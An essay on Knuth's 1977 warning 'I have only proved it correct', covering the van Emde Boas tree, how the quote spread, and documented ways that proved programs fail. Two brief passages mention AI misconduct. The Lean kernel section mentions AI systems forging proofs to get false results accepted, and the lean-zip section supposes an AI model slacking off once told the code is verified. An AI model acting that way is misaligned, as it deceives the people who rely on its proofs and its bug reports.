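# Knuth's "Beware of bugs in the above code; I have only proved it correct ..."

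## What Knuth wrote in 1977, and about which code

In March 1977 the American computer scientist Donald Knuth, who writes the multi-volume textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, ended a five-page memo with the warning "Beware of bugs in the above code; I have only proved it correct ..." The sentence became one of the best-known sayings in programming, usually as a reminder that a mathematical proof about a program does not guarantee that the program works. The memo described a way of storing a changing set of whole numbers so that a computer can quickly find the smallest, the largest or the next one in order.

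Knuth writes in *Frequently Asked Questions* that on March 22, 1977, he was drafting Section 7.1 of the textbook when he read four papers by the Dutch computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas. They turned out to suit Chapter 8 better than Chapter 7. He wrote a memo about them, "Notes on the van Emde Boas construction of priority deques", subtitled "An instructive use of recursion". On March 29 he mailed it to van Emde Boas, with copies to Robert Tarjan and John Hopcroft. In their December 1975 report, *Design and implementation of an efficient priority queue*, van Emde Boas, Kaas and Zijlstra had thanked Hopcroft for suggesting the problem and credited Tarjan with the suggestions behind one extension of it.

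### Proving and trying

Proving a program correct and trying it both start from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do. For an operation called "successor", the specification might be to return the smallest member of the set that is strictly larger than a given number x. Specifications usually come with conditions. In *Thirty nine years of stratified trees*, his 2013 look back at his data structure, van Emde Boas ruled out inserting a number already in the set and left it to the programmer to make sure this never happens.

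A *correctness proof* is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, under stated assumptions about the machine and the inputs. It covers every permitted input, including those that nobody would think to try. For a recursive program, which calls itself on smaller versions of the same problem, the proof usually uses induction. The author shows that the program is correct for the smallest case, and then that it is correct for the next size up whenever it is correct for smaller cases.

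Knuth's proof was a *hand proof*, which people write and check by reading. Hand proofs skip steps that look obvious, and the program on the page may differ by a character from the one the author has in mind. For a *machine-checked proof*, someone writes the argument in a formal language and a computer program checks every step. Turning a hand proof into a machine-checked one is a separate project, even when the hand proof is published and well regarded. Kanazawa's *Verification of the Garsia–Wachs Algorithm* uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to do this for a 1988 proof that Knuth printed in Volume 3 of his textbook. Kanazawa knew of no earlier formal version. The work also produced a simpler variant of the algorithm that is easier to prove correct.

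*Testing*, Knuth's "trying", means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what was expected. It covers only those inputs, which are always few compared with the possibilities. For example, a universe of about a million numbers has 2 to the power of a million possible subsets. But a test compiles the program's actual text and runs it on a real machine, so it can expose a mistyped name or a wrong constant that a reader of the proof missed.

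### The van Emde Boas tree

Suppose a program must store a changing set of whole numbers from 0 to u − 1, a range called the *universe*, whose size is u. The program must insert and delete numbers, test whether a number is in the set, and find the smallest member, the largest, and the nearest one above or below a given number. A *priority deque* is a data structure that holds such a set and gives quick access to its smallest and largest members.

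Simple designs do only half of this well. With a row of u bits, a 1 for each member, a program can insert, delete and test for membership in a single step, but it may have to scan most of the row to find the next member. A sorted linked list gives the next member in a single step, but inserting, deleting or testing for membership may require scanning most of the list. The standard compromise in 1974 was a balanced tree, where the time per operation grows with log n for a set of n numbers. No method that relies on comparisons alone can improve on that, because inserting n numbers and then repeatedly extracting the smallest sorts them, and sorting by comparison takes on the order of n log n steps. If the numbers are whole and come from a limited range, a program can also look at their digits. Van Emde Boas used this during a short postdoctoral stay at Cornell University in the fall of 1974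 to reduce the time per operation to the order of log log u.

As textbooks now teach it, the structure splits the universe into √u blocks of √u numbers each. Every block is a smaller structure of the same kind, and so is the *summary*, which holds the indices of the non-empty blocks. (Van Emde Boas calls the blocks galaxies and the summary the cluster.) Each structure, large or small, also keeps its smallest member, largest member and count in separate fields that the program can read immediately.

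If u = 256, there are 16 blocks of 16, with blocks and positions both numbered from 0. The number 177 equals 11 × 16 + 1, so it belongs in block 11 at position 1. In binary, 177 is 10110001, and the computer only has to split these eight digits in half to find the block and position. The first four, 1011, are binary for 11, and the last four, 0001, are binary for 1.

To insert 177, the program first checks block 11. If the block already holds a number, say 180 at position 4, then the summary already includes block 11, and the program only has to insert 1 into the block, a universe of 16. If the block is empty, the program must insert 11 into the summary, also a universe of 16, and put 1 into the block. Putting a number into an empty block takes very little time, because the program just writes 1 into the fields for the smallest and largest members and sets the count to one, without going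 down into the block's own sub-blocks. When a second number arrives, the program first has to push the earlier one down a level, which also takes a fixed amount of time because the structures it moves into are empty.

Searching works the same way. Suppose the set is {5, 180, 200}. To find the successor of 177, which is at position 1 of block 11, the program compares 1 with the largest occupied position in that block, 4. Since 1 is smaller, the program searches block 11 and finds 180. For the successor of 185, at position 9 of the same block, the comparison shows that the block holds nothing larger. The program then searches the summary for the next occupied block, 12, reads that block's smallest position, 8, and returns 12 × 16 + 8 = 200. Both cases need only one search in a universe of 16.

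Write T(u) for the time an operation takes, and O(1) for an amount of work that does not depend on u. If both recursive calls were costly, the time would satisfy

T(u) = 2T(√u) + O(1).

Taking a square root halves the number of binary digits, so the universe shrinks from 256 to 16 to 4 to 2, three steps in all. Doubling the calls three times gives eight calls at the bottom. Eight is log 256, with logarithms to base 2, and that is no gain over the older trees. With only one costly call,

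T(u) = T(√u) + O(1),

and the program passes through three stages, where three is log log 256. In general the solution is O(log log u). Northeastern University's *Van Emde Boas Tree*, a set of lecture notes, gets the same bound by thinking of a binary search. A tree over the universe has k = log u levels, and a search that halves k each time needs about log k steps. The advantage disappears when the set is very sparse, with only about log u members, since log n is then just as small.

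### What Knuth changed, and the code on the last page

In his 1975 conference paper, *Preserving order in a forest in less than logarithmic time*, van Emde Boas sketched the recursive idea, including the √n blocks, a "hyper-queue" to hold them, and the recurrence with its log log solution. He then developed a different method, which treated the universe as the leaves of a binary tree and ran a binary search over the tree's levels, following pointers stored in advance.

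He did so because of a rule about how to count running time. Theorists measured algorithms on an idealized computer, the random access machine, and commonly counted each instruction as one unit of time, however large the numbers involved. Under that rule, multiplication can produce enormous numbers in very few steps. Starting with 2 and squaring twenty times gives a result with more than a million binary digits. Anyone who counted time this way was therefore supposed to avoid multiplication and division, but finding the block and position of 177 means dividing by 16. The ban made little practical sense in this case. The divisors are powers of two, so a real machine can divide by shifting bits, and the results are never larger than the original number. Van Emde Boas later called his compliance a case of "scientific social control by the environment".

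Each node of van Emde Boas's tree carried pointers to ancestors at several heights, which raised memory use to the order of u log log u. The procedures also needed a vocabulary of ranks, canonical subtrees and branch points that he still found hard to present nearly four decades later. Early in 1977 he solved the memory problem in a preprint that used the division into blocks once, without recursion. *The correspondence between Donald E. Knuth and Peter van Emde Boas*, a facsimile edition of their letters, presents the memo as Knuth's reply to that preprint.

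Knuth applied the division into blocks at every level and, in van Emde Boas's words, multiplied and divided "without hesitation". To van Emde Boas's knowledge, the memo is the first written version of this fully recursive form, which later textbooks adopted. He came to think that Knuth's contribution was "severely underestimated". The memo remained an unpublished classroom note for 36 years, until van Emde Boas put the facsimile online in 2013, so people who quoted its last sentence before then had no published copy of the code to look at.

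The warning is the final sentence on the memo's last page, so "the above code" most naturally means the code fragments on that page. The memo covers both how the scheme scales for large u and practical versions for small universes, and the fragments belong to the practical part. They set out a three-level version rather than the general recursive scheme. The notation is modelled on the programming language Simula, with bit shifts and explicit addresses, meaning that the program calculates where in memory each piece sits. For u = 2^20, or 1,048,576 possible members, the structure takes 242,937 bytes, which is less than two bits per possible member and small enough for the main memory of an IBM 360, a common mainframe of the time.

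This makes the warning more specific than it sounds when quoted alone. The recursive scheme lends itself to proof because each level works like the one above it. A version with fixed levels and calculated addresses also depends on shifting by the right number of places and adding the right offset. A mistake in either can break the program even if the reasoning is sound, and is easy to miss when reading a hand proof. Running the program once has a fair chance of revealing it.

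### The ten-dollar prize and the students' program

In a letter enclosed with the memo, Knuth claimed part of a $10 prize that van Emde Boas had offered for a correctness proof of his procedures. Van Emde Boas had apparently made the offer in his talk at the 1975 conference, since the printed paper does not mention it. Knuth argued that he had earned a share because his top-down version did away with ranks, canonical subtrees and branch points, and proving correctness would now be much easier.

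Van Emde Boas conceded that his original was needlessly complicated and explained that he had been told not to use multiplications. But he rejected Knuth's claim to the prize, because it was for a proof of the original procedures and Knuth's were different. Unwinding the recursion in Knuth's version would not alone produce the original, which treats the left and right halves of each subtree separately, because the recursive version has no such halves. He also sent Knuth, by separate mail, a tile with a Dutch windmill on it, one of his traditional gifts.

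The refusal was fair because a correctness proof applies only to one particular program. Proving one program correct does not prove another correct, even if they share a specification and an underlying idea.

The original procedures, worked out on paper, had already turned out to contain errors. In the spring of 1975 van Emde Boas was helping to teach an advanced programming course in Amsterdam, and he offered the implementation of his structure as a term project. Two students, R. Kaas and E. Zijlstra, implemented it in Pascal. They fixed what van Emde Boas later called "some hideous errors" in his code. They also found a recursive way to delete a number, which he had tried and failed to find, and he made them co-authors on the journal paper.

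The December 1975 report by van Emde Boas and colleagues says only that implementing the original "desk-written algorithms" removed all their bugs, and does not list them. Its acknowledgements thank Zvi Galil, another computer scientist, for checking the original arguments, so a second expert had gone over the reasoning and the code still had serious mistakes. This is not quite what Knuth warned about, because nobody had proved those procedures correct, and the prize for doing so was still on offer two years later. Some of the errors may also have come to light while the students were writing the program rather than running it. As evidence that the finished program worked, the report describes a correct run with a universe of 2,048 numbers, in 53,248 words of memory. That is 26 words for each possible member, while Knuth's version for the larger universe needed less than two bits for each.

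Deletion continued to cause trouble. One common modern version of the structure stores its smallest member only in a separate field, not in any block. To delete 5 from the set 5, 180 and 200, the program must find the first occupied block, 11, and take its smallest number, 180, as the new minimum. It must then remove 180 from block 11, check whether the block is now empty and, since it is, remove block 11 from the summary. Each step depends on the one before, and there are further cases for the largest member and for a set with only one member. When van Emde Boas wrote his history in 2013, Wikipedia contributors were debating on the talk page for the structure's article whether the article's delete procedure was correct. He reported the dispute and added, "Remember Knuth's warning!"

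Eight years later Thomas Ammer and Peter Lammich published a machine-checked proof for van Emde Boas trees, written in the proof assistant Isabelle. It covers the results and running time of the operations in their own implementation.

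## How the sentence spread, and how it fits Knuth's own practice

Until 2013, few people could have read the warning in the memo's final line, below the code, other than its three recipients and perhaps some of Knuth's students. Van Emde Boas gave a full reference to the memo in his last paper on the structure, but that paper was in Dutch and was about priority deques. How and when the warning reached a wider public is unknown.

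### The first dated appearances

Knuth's warning does not appear in Jon Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (1985), where it would have fit naturally. For this column, printed in the September 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, Bentley had asked readers for advice short enough to fit on a car bumper. The column includes a group of maxims on debugging, as well as Knuth's observation that a few percent of a program's code usually takes up over half its running time. The warning's absence is weak evidence, because Bentley depended on what readers sent in, but it suggests that the sentence was not yet a stock quotation.

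The earliest dated appearance found so far is in an email of May 16, 1995. Mark Heckman, at the University of California, Davis, sent it to a mailing list for users of HOL, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. Someone on the list had asked for the source of a saying by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Re: Question on Dijkstra Quote*, Heckman (1995) asked for the source of a "second-hand quote attributed to Knuth" that he had once read. The sentence was therefore already being passed around without its source.

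Sara Kalvala of Cambridge University replied the next day under the same title (Kalvala 1995). Kalvala was "pretty sure" that the line came from Knuth's paper "A Simple Program Whose Proof Isn't", but did not have the book at hand to check. The guess was wrong, since Knuth traces the sentence to the memo, but it was reasonable because that paper is about proving a small program correct when one could simply test it.

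The sentence also spread through *fortune*, a Unix program that prints a random saying, often when someone logs in. The collection distributed with Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, includes it word for word, signed "Donald Knuth". The collection's version number, 9708, probably stands for August 1997. Debian's description of the collection (1995) lists a file of computer sayings, but Knuth's may not have been among them. Older fortune files or Usenet, a network of discussion groups that preceded web forums, may well hold earlier examples.

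By the time programmers kept blogs, they could quote the sentence with no introduction beyond Knuth's name. Haacked's *Awesome Knuth Quote On Code Proofs* (November 2007) shared it as a "gem" that a friend had found, in a discussion of unit testing, the practice of writing small automatic tests for each part of a program. Arment (2008) posted it without comment, adding only a credit to the person who had shared it.

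People evidently kept asking Knuth about the sentence, because his list of frequently asked questions has an entry for the "exact citation" of his "oft-cited comment about bugs". The memo itself took longer to become accessible. Van Emde Boas mentions in his 2013 history that he had promised seven years earlier to make it available.

### What changed in the wording

Some rewordings, such as "program" for "code", don't change the meaning. The version Heckman remembered ends "I haven't tried it yet", which suggests that Knuth was about to run the program. He may have been, but he didn't say so in the memo.

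Accounts of whom Knuth was warning changed too. An older version of Wikipedia's article on Knuth said he was warning "users of his software", and a later one said "a correspondent". The later version is much more accurate, because Knuth was writing to van Emde Boas. Software users would expect the author to have run the program before releasing it, so the older version makes Knuth look either careless or facetious. A colleague reading a memo would take the warning as ordinary and useful information about how far the work had got.

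In Knuth's memo, "the above code" refers to particular lines on the page, which he had proved correct but not tried. Fortune files and blogs quote the sentence without the code, so readers take it to be about something general, such as programs or proofs. By "only", Knuth meant that he had done one of two jobs, but when the sentence is read as a maxim, the word seems to imply that proving a program correct is the lesser job.

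An October 2014 discussion among users of the D programming language shows both readings. One participant quoted Knuth as having "only proven that the code is correct, not tested it", which drops "the above". Another replied that quotes like this prove what a cool guy Knuth is. Grostad (2014), in *Program logic bugs vs input/environmental errors*, objected that the quote proved only that Knuth had not tested the code in his memo, and had probably not run the proof through a verifier either. The memo supports this reading, though it spoils a good joke.

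### Dijkstra's saying

Writers often pair Knuth's sentence with Dijkstra's remark about testing, which started the 1995 email exchange. Dijkstra, a prominent advocate of reasoning about programs mathematically, attended a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969. The conference report, dated April 1970, quotes him as saying "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". PrivacyTools' *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, a copy of a Wikiquote page, lists this as possibly the earliest documented use of the remark.

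Dijkstra's saying has gone through as many versions as Knuth's. Bentley's column has "can show the presence of bugs, but not their absence", and the person asking in 1995 remembered a longer, harsher version in which testing was "useless" for showing that errors are absent. These changes did little to distort its meaning, because the saying was general to begin with.

One failed test shows that a program has a bug, but a program can pass many tests and still have one. Bentley gives an example from the early 1960s involving a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a machine can run. Vic Vyssotsky of Bell Labs spent a week making one of the compiler's routines run very fast and introduced a bug. The bug came to light two years later, and the routine had never run in more than 100,000 uses of the compiler.

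Bentley's own testing had missed a bug in a similar way. In one procedure he had set a variable to *n* when it should have been *u*. In every test he ran, *n* and *u* happened to be equal, so the program gave the right answers.

The same column contains an example of the trouble Knuth was warning about. Bentley corrected a "horrible typographical error" from his July column, where the typesetter had misread a 1 as a 7, so a line of code added 7 instead of 1 to a number.

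The two sayings therefore complement each other. Dijkstra's is about the inputs nobody tried, and Knuth's, in its original setting, is about possible slips between the reasoning and the written program. The computer scientist Butler Lampson put them side by side in his 2020 guide to system design. Read together, they support both proving and testing a program more clearly than either does alone. Gwern Branwen has also used Knuth's sentence in an essay on existential risk, as a general motto for doubting one's own reasoning.

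### Did Knuth distrust proofs?

Softpanorama, a website about Unix and programming, credits Knuth with a "crucial contribution to dispelling 'correctness proof' mythology" and cites the sentence as its evidence. This is the popular reading, put bluntly, and it fits badly with the letter Knuth sent with the memo, in which he claimed a share of van Emde Boas's prize for a correctness proof.

Knuth had a lasting interest in proofs. He wrote in a memoir of Robert Floyd, one of the founders of program proof, that he had learned the subject from him. He also had a practical reason to value careful reasoning. By his own account, he learned to program when people were lucky to get five minutes a day on the machine, so a program had to be right when they wrote it.

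But Knuth also tested his programs. To check TeX, the typesetting system he began in the late 1970s, he wrote input intended to break it. He also logged the changes he made during development and later sorted them into fifteen kinds of error, including "an algorithm awry", where his original method had turned out to be wrong. He expects errors in his books too, and pays readers $2.56 for each one they find. He calls 256 pennies "one hexadecimal dollar" because 256 is written as 100 in hexadecimal (base 16).

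The paper that Kalvala mistook for the source of the sentence is the best evidence of what Knuth wanted from a proof. He wrote it in 1989 for Dijkstra's sixtieth birthday, about a problem he had met in TeX. TeX stores a fraction as a whole number of 65,536ths. The closest it can get to 0.4 is 26,214/65,536, which rounds to 0.39999 at five digits, so a user who typed 0.4 could see 0.39999 printed back. Knuth wanted the shortest decimal that TeX would store as the same number, and he had a program of a few lines, called P2, to find it.

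P2 starts from the range of decimals that TeX would store as 26,214, which extends half a unit to either side. It reads off the digits of the upper end of that range until the digits so far make a number inside the range. To avoid fractions, it multiplies the upper end and the width of the range by ten, which gives 10 × 26,214 + 5 = 262,145 and 10. Dividing 262,145 by 65,536 gives the first digit, 4, and a remainder of 1, which measures how far 0.4 lies below the upper end. P2 then multiplies the remainder and the width by ten again, which gives 10 and 100. Since the remainder is no larger than the width, 0.4 is inside the range and the program stops. If a fraction needs a fifth digit, P2 adds a rounding step.

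There are only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Cox (2026) recounts in *Pulling a New Proof from Knuth's Fixed-Point Printer* that Knuth noted the problem was a counterexample to Dijkstra's saying, since testing can show the absence of bugs here. Knuth still wanted a proof that would show why P2 works, and Kalvala recalled him asking for one that was "comprehensible and educational". He found a proof but did not consider it simple, and he ended his paper by asking whether anyone had a better one.

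The programmer Russ Cox answered on January 10, 2026, Knuth's 88th birthday. He began with a slower program that is easy to prove correct. It rounds the fraction to one digit, then two, and so on, and returns the first result that reads back as the same fraction. He then turned it into P2 through small changes and proved that the important ones were safe. After each change, he ran the new version against P2 on all 65,536 fractions, and they agreed every time. The slow program also helped with testing, because trying every input is useful only with a way to know the right answers.

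### "Claude's Cycles": tried first, then proved

In early 2026 Knuth was in the opposite position from 1977. He had a method that other people had tried many times with complete success, but he had no proof that it was correct.

In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes a problem that came up while he was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. The problem concerns a cubic grid with *m* points along each side. Three one-way steps lead from each point, each increasing a different coordinate by 1, or returning it to 0 if it is already *m* − 1. The task is to divide all the steps among three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had solved it for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every *m* from 4 to 16, but neither had a general method.

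Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. After about an hour and 31 rounds of exploration, it produced a short program that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then tested the program on all 50 odd values of *m* from 3 to 101, and it gave a correct result each time. The largest grid had just over a million points. He concluded, "quite reasonably" in Knuth's opinion, that the odd case was solved. "Of course," Knuth added, "a rigorous proof was still needed."

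Unlike P2, this program can't be tried on every input, because there are infinitely many odd numbers. Knuth wrote the proof himself. For the first of the three trips, he showed that the route covers all the points with one value of the first coordinate before it moves on to the next value. The proof must also show that the route misses no points within such a layer. In the first layer, the third coordinate increases by 2 each time the three coordinates add up to a multiple of *m*, again counting round from *m* − 1 to 0. For *m* = 5 it takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, which is all of them. If *m* were even, steps of 2 would reach only half of the values. The proof therefore also explains why this route needs *m* to be odd, which 50 successful tests do not.

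Claude got stuck on the even sizes, and Stappers eventually stopped the search. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had settled those too.

Knuth's note also shows how a pattern can pass early tests and then fail. He took all 11,502 round trips for *m* = 3 and used a fixed rule to extend each one to larger odd grids. Of these, 1,012 still visited every point at *m* = 5. Sixteen of those failed at *m* = 7, and the other 996 work for every odd size.

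## What a correctness proof can and cannot establish

When people quote Knuth's sentence to make a point about proofs in general, the argument behind it usually runs like this:

1. A correctness proof is about a mathematical description of a program.
2. What runs is a physical machine.
3. The description and the machine can differ.
4. So a program that someone has proved correct can still fail.

The argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows. People who work on proofs mostly accept it. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) has a section on "the validity of proofs versus the validity of implementations". In *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), the mathematician Thomas Hales includes among "the usual disclaimers" that proofs concern idealized descriptions, while every physical device is prone to failure. Stray particles, for example, cause a steady trickle of errors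 in computer memory, at a rate that depends partly on altitude.

The argument has still caused quarrels. The philosopher James Fetzer published a long version of it in *Communications of the ACM* in 1988, and the verification researchers Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) protested in a letter to the magazine. People disagree about how much weight to put on the word "can". The answer depends on where the failures come from and whether anyone can do something about them. The mistake may be in the proof, the specification, the assumptions about the machine, or the software and hardware that the proof relies on.

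### When the proof is wrong

In *Programming by action clusters* (1969), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described a way of building programs out of small groups of statements. His example was a short program that breaks a text into lines, fitting as many words on each line as a maximum length allows. According to the blog post *On formalism in specifications* (2016), Naur published the program with a proof that it met the requirements.

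Later readers found several errors in the program, which John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart discussed in their 1975 paper *Toward a theory of test data selection*. One error put an unwanted blank before the first word of the output in nearly every case, so running the program once would almost certainly have revealed it.

Naur's proof was faulty, so strictly speaking his program is not an example of a proved program that failed. But neither readers in 1969 nor the people who received Knuth's memo could easily tell a faulty proof from a sound one.

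In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that this problem was worse for programs than for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, teach it, and use the result in their own work. Mistakes survive even then. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Proofs about programs are long and dull, they argued, so nobody would give them even that much attention. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier, gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", and would need blind faith to trust that message.

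Dijkstra had already rejected the charge that proving programs is dull. In a 1976 talk, *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs*, he described spending several weeks on a 19-page document that developed and proved four procedures, 39 lines of code in all. He found the work exciting. He also disliked the idea of leaving the checking to a machine, because he saw a proof as a record of his own understanding, and nobody else could do the understanding for him.

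Machine checking has nonetheless turned out to be the best reply to De Millo and his co-authors. A proof checker applies the same rules at line 15,000 as at line 1. In HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales describes, every theorem has to pass through a *kernel*, the code that applies the rules of logic. The kernel is only about 400 lines long, and many logicians, mathematicians and computer scientists have read it. People therefore still provide the scrutiny that the 1979 paper found missing, but they apply it once, to the checker, instead of to each proof. Hales judged machine-checked results to be "orders of magnitude more reliable" than ordinary refereed papers, but Knuth's proof was done by hand and was not machine-checked.

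Kernels can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, written for the proof assistant Lean. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the proof was a forgery that exploited a missing check in the kernel, and that the same trick could prove 0 = 1. Another programmer traced the bug three days later, and a corrected test version of Lean was available the day after that. The forgery worked because two internal codes had been deliberately made to coincide. An honest author would be very unlikely to do this by accident, so the main danger is proofs from people or AI systems that are trying to get a false result accepted.

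### When the specification leaves something out

A reader who had spent ten years on statistical and econometric software wrote *Letter to the Editor* in support of the 1979 paper. The reader could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful, and divided software errors into two main kinds, bugs in the implementation and errors in the specification. A correctness proof does not help with errors in the specification, because it only compares the program with the specification.

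Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. Given 3, 1, 2, the program should return 1, 2, 3, but a program that returns an empty list also meets the specification. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules that out, but still allows 0, 0, 0. Also requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules out the zeros, but allows 1, 1, 1. The specification still omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without that requirement, someone could write a valid machine-checked proof that a program meets the specification, even though the program destroys the data.

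Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people intended, but people can test it. Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) work through an example in *QED at Large*, a survey of how people build large proofs. Their program matches text against patterns, and they suggest checking the definition of a match on a few strings where the right answer is obvious, including some that should not match. They then connect the program to a theory of patterns that others had written. The same approach works for sorting. Anyone who asks whether the specification would accept 0, 0, 0 as an answer to 3, 1, 2 will notice the missing condition, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

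Another way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this to IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server that carries out "add one" twice ends up with the wrong total. IronFleet had code to discard the duplicates. The researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the property they were proving differently. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

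### When the machine differs from the model

Binary search finds an item in a sorted array by checking the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating this on the rest. The program keeps the ends of the remaining range in the variables *low* and *high*, and computes the middle as (low + high) / 2, rounded down. Bentley worked through a version in "Writing Correct Programs", his December 1983 column in *Communications of the ACM*. He proved it correct and tested it in his book *Programming Pearls*.

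Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the binary search Jon Bentley had proved correct in *Programming Pearls* had a bug. Bloch had made the same mistake in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

Java stores these variables in 32 bits, so the largest value they can hold is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A sum above that wraps around into the negative numbers, which amounts to subtracting 2^32. With low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000:

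low + high = 3,100,000,000

stored sum = 3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,194,967,296

midpoint = −1,194,967,296 / 2 = −597,483,648

The midpoint should be 1,550,000,000, but the computed value is negative. Arrays have no negative positions, so the Java program stops with an error, and in C the results are unpredictable.

A proof that treats the variables as ordinary whole numbers, with no upper limit, misses this completely. If low ≤ high, then

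2 × low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 × high,

and halving everything shows that the midpoint lies between low and high. Nothing is wrong with that reasoning, except that the computer does not have those numbers.

In a proof about 32-bit integers, the author first has to show that low + high is no more than 2,147,483,647. The rest of the program guarantees only that each of them is a valid position in the array, which can be as high as 2,147,483,646. Their sum could therefore reach 4,294,967,292, and the proof cannot go on. At this point the author can restrict the program to arrays of at most 2^30 items, about a billion, and state the restriction in the specification. Or the author can change the line to

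low + (high − low) / 2,

where no intermediate result is ever larger than high. In the example, high − low is 100,000,000, half of that is 50,000,000, and adding low gives 1,550,000,000. A third option is to use a language whose integers grow as needed, so that the machine fits the simpler proof. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blamed the whole problem on languages that lack them.

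Bloch's lesson was that proving a program correct is not enough and "you have to test it too", which is also Knuth's warning. But this bug is an odd example of that lesson, because Bentley did test the program. The bug only appears with arrays of about a billion items, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. A proof with the right model of the machine would have found it before any computer was big enough to show it.

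Getting the model right is harder than it sounds, though. Bloch's article originally gave a fix for C that added the two numbers first and handled any overflow afterwards. In 2008 a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so the fix was not guaranteed to work.

### When the fault is in what the proof takes for granted

Every proof about a running program relies on things its author did not prove, called the *trusted base*. These include the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and any unverified code the program calls.

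Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers that have to stay consistent even when messages are lost and machines crash. The team read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it.

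They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the developers had proved correct.

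Many of the bugs were mundane. Verdi's shim layer erased the old copy of its data before saving a new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost both. One of IronFleet's tools read only the first message in the verifier's output. If the prover crashed, the crash report came second, so the tool missed it and would pass any program. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, and code generated from a verified part of the system ran out of memory if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

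For comparison, the team sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warned against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objected that the fair comparison is with other ways of finding bugs, given the same resources. That is a good objection, and the study's data cannot settle it. Proofs take a lot of work. Ringer and colleagues report that the first correctness proofs for one operating system kernel took around 20 person-years.

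A similar case dates from April 2026. A group of AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. A "compressor" that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so a library needs other theorems as well. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author had an AI model *fuzz* the library, running it on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. The author first removed the proofs and documentation, in case the model stopped looking for bugs once it learned that the code was verified.

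In about 105 million runs, the model found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. That code accepted any file size listed in the archive, so a 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24 bytes. When n was at its maximum, 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program allocated 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. This is the same kind of integer overflow as Bloch's bug, but with 64 bits instead of 32. Lean (2026) fixed it in a release on April 14.

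Lean's kernel ordinarily checks each step of a proof, but an author can choose to save time by letting Lean compile a calculation, run it and accept the answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the risk of trusting the compiled answer. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string in an extreme case, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The security firm combined the two answers to get a contradiction, from which one can prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's own list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

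### Random tests on a verified compiler

The best evidence on the other side comes from compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct output, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

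Over three years they reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. They also tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program should. Its front end, the first stage of the compiler, had no proof at that time and contained six bugs that silently produced wrong code. Two other bugs came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit a certain number to the 16 bits available for it, but the next tool in the chain rejected the bad code. They also found a handful of crashes.

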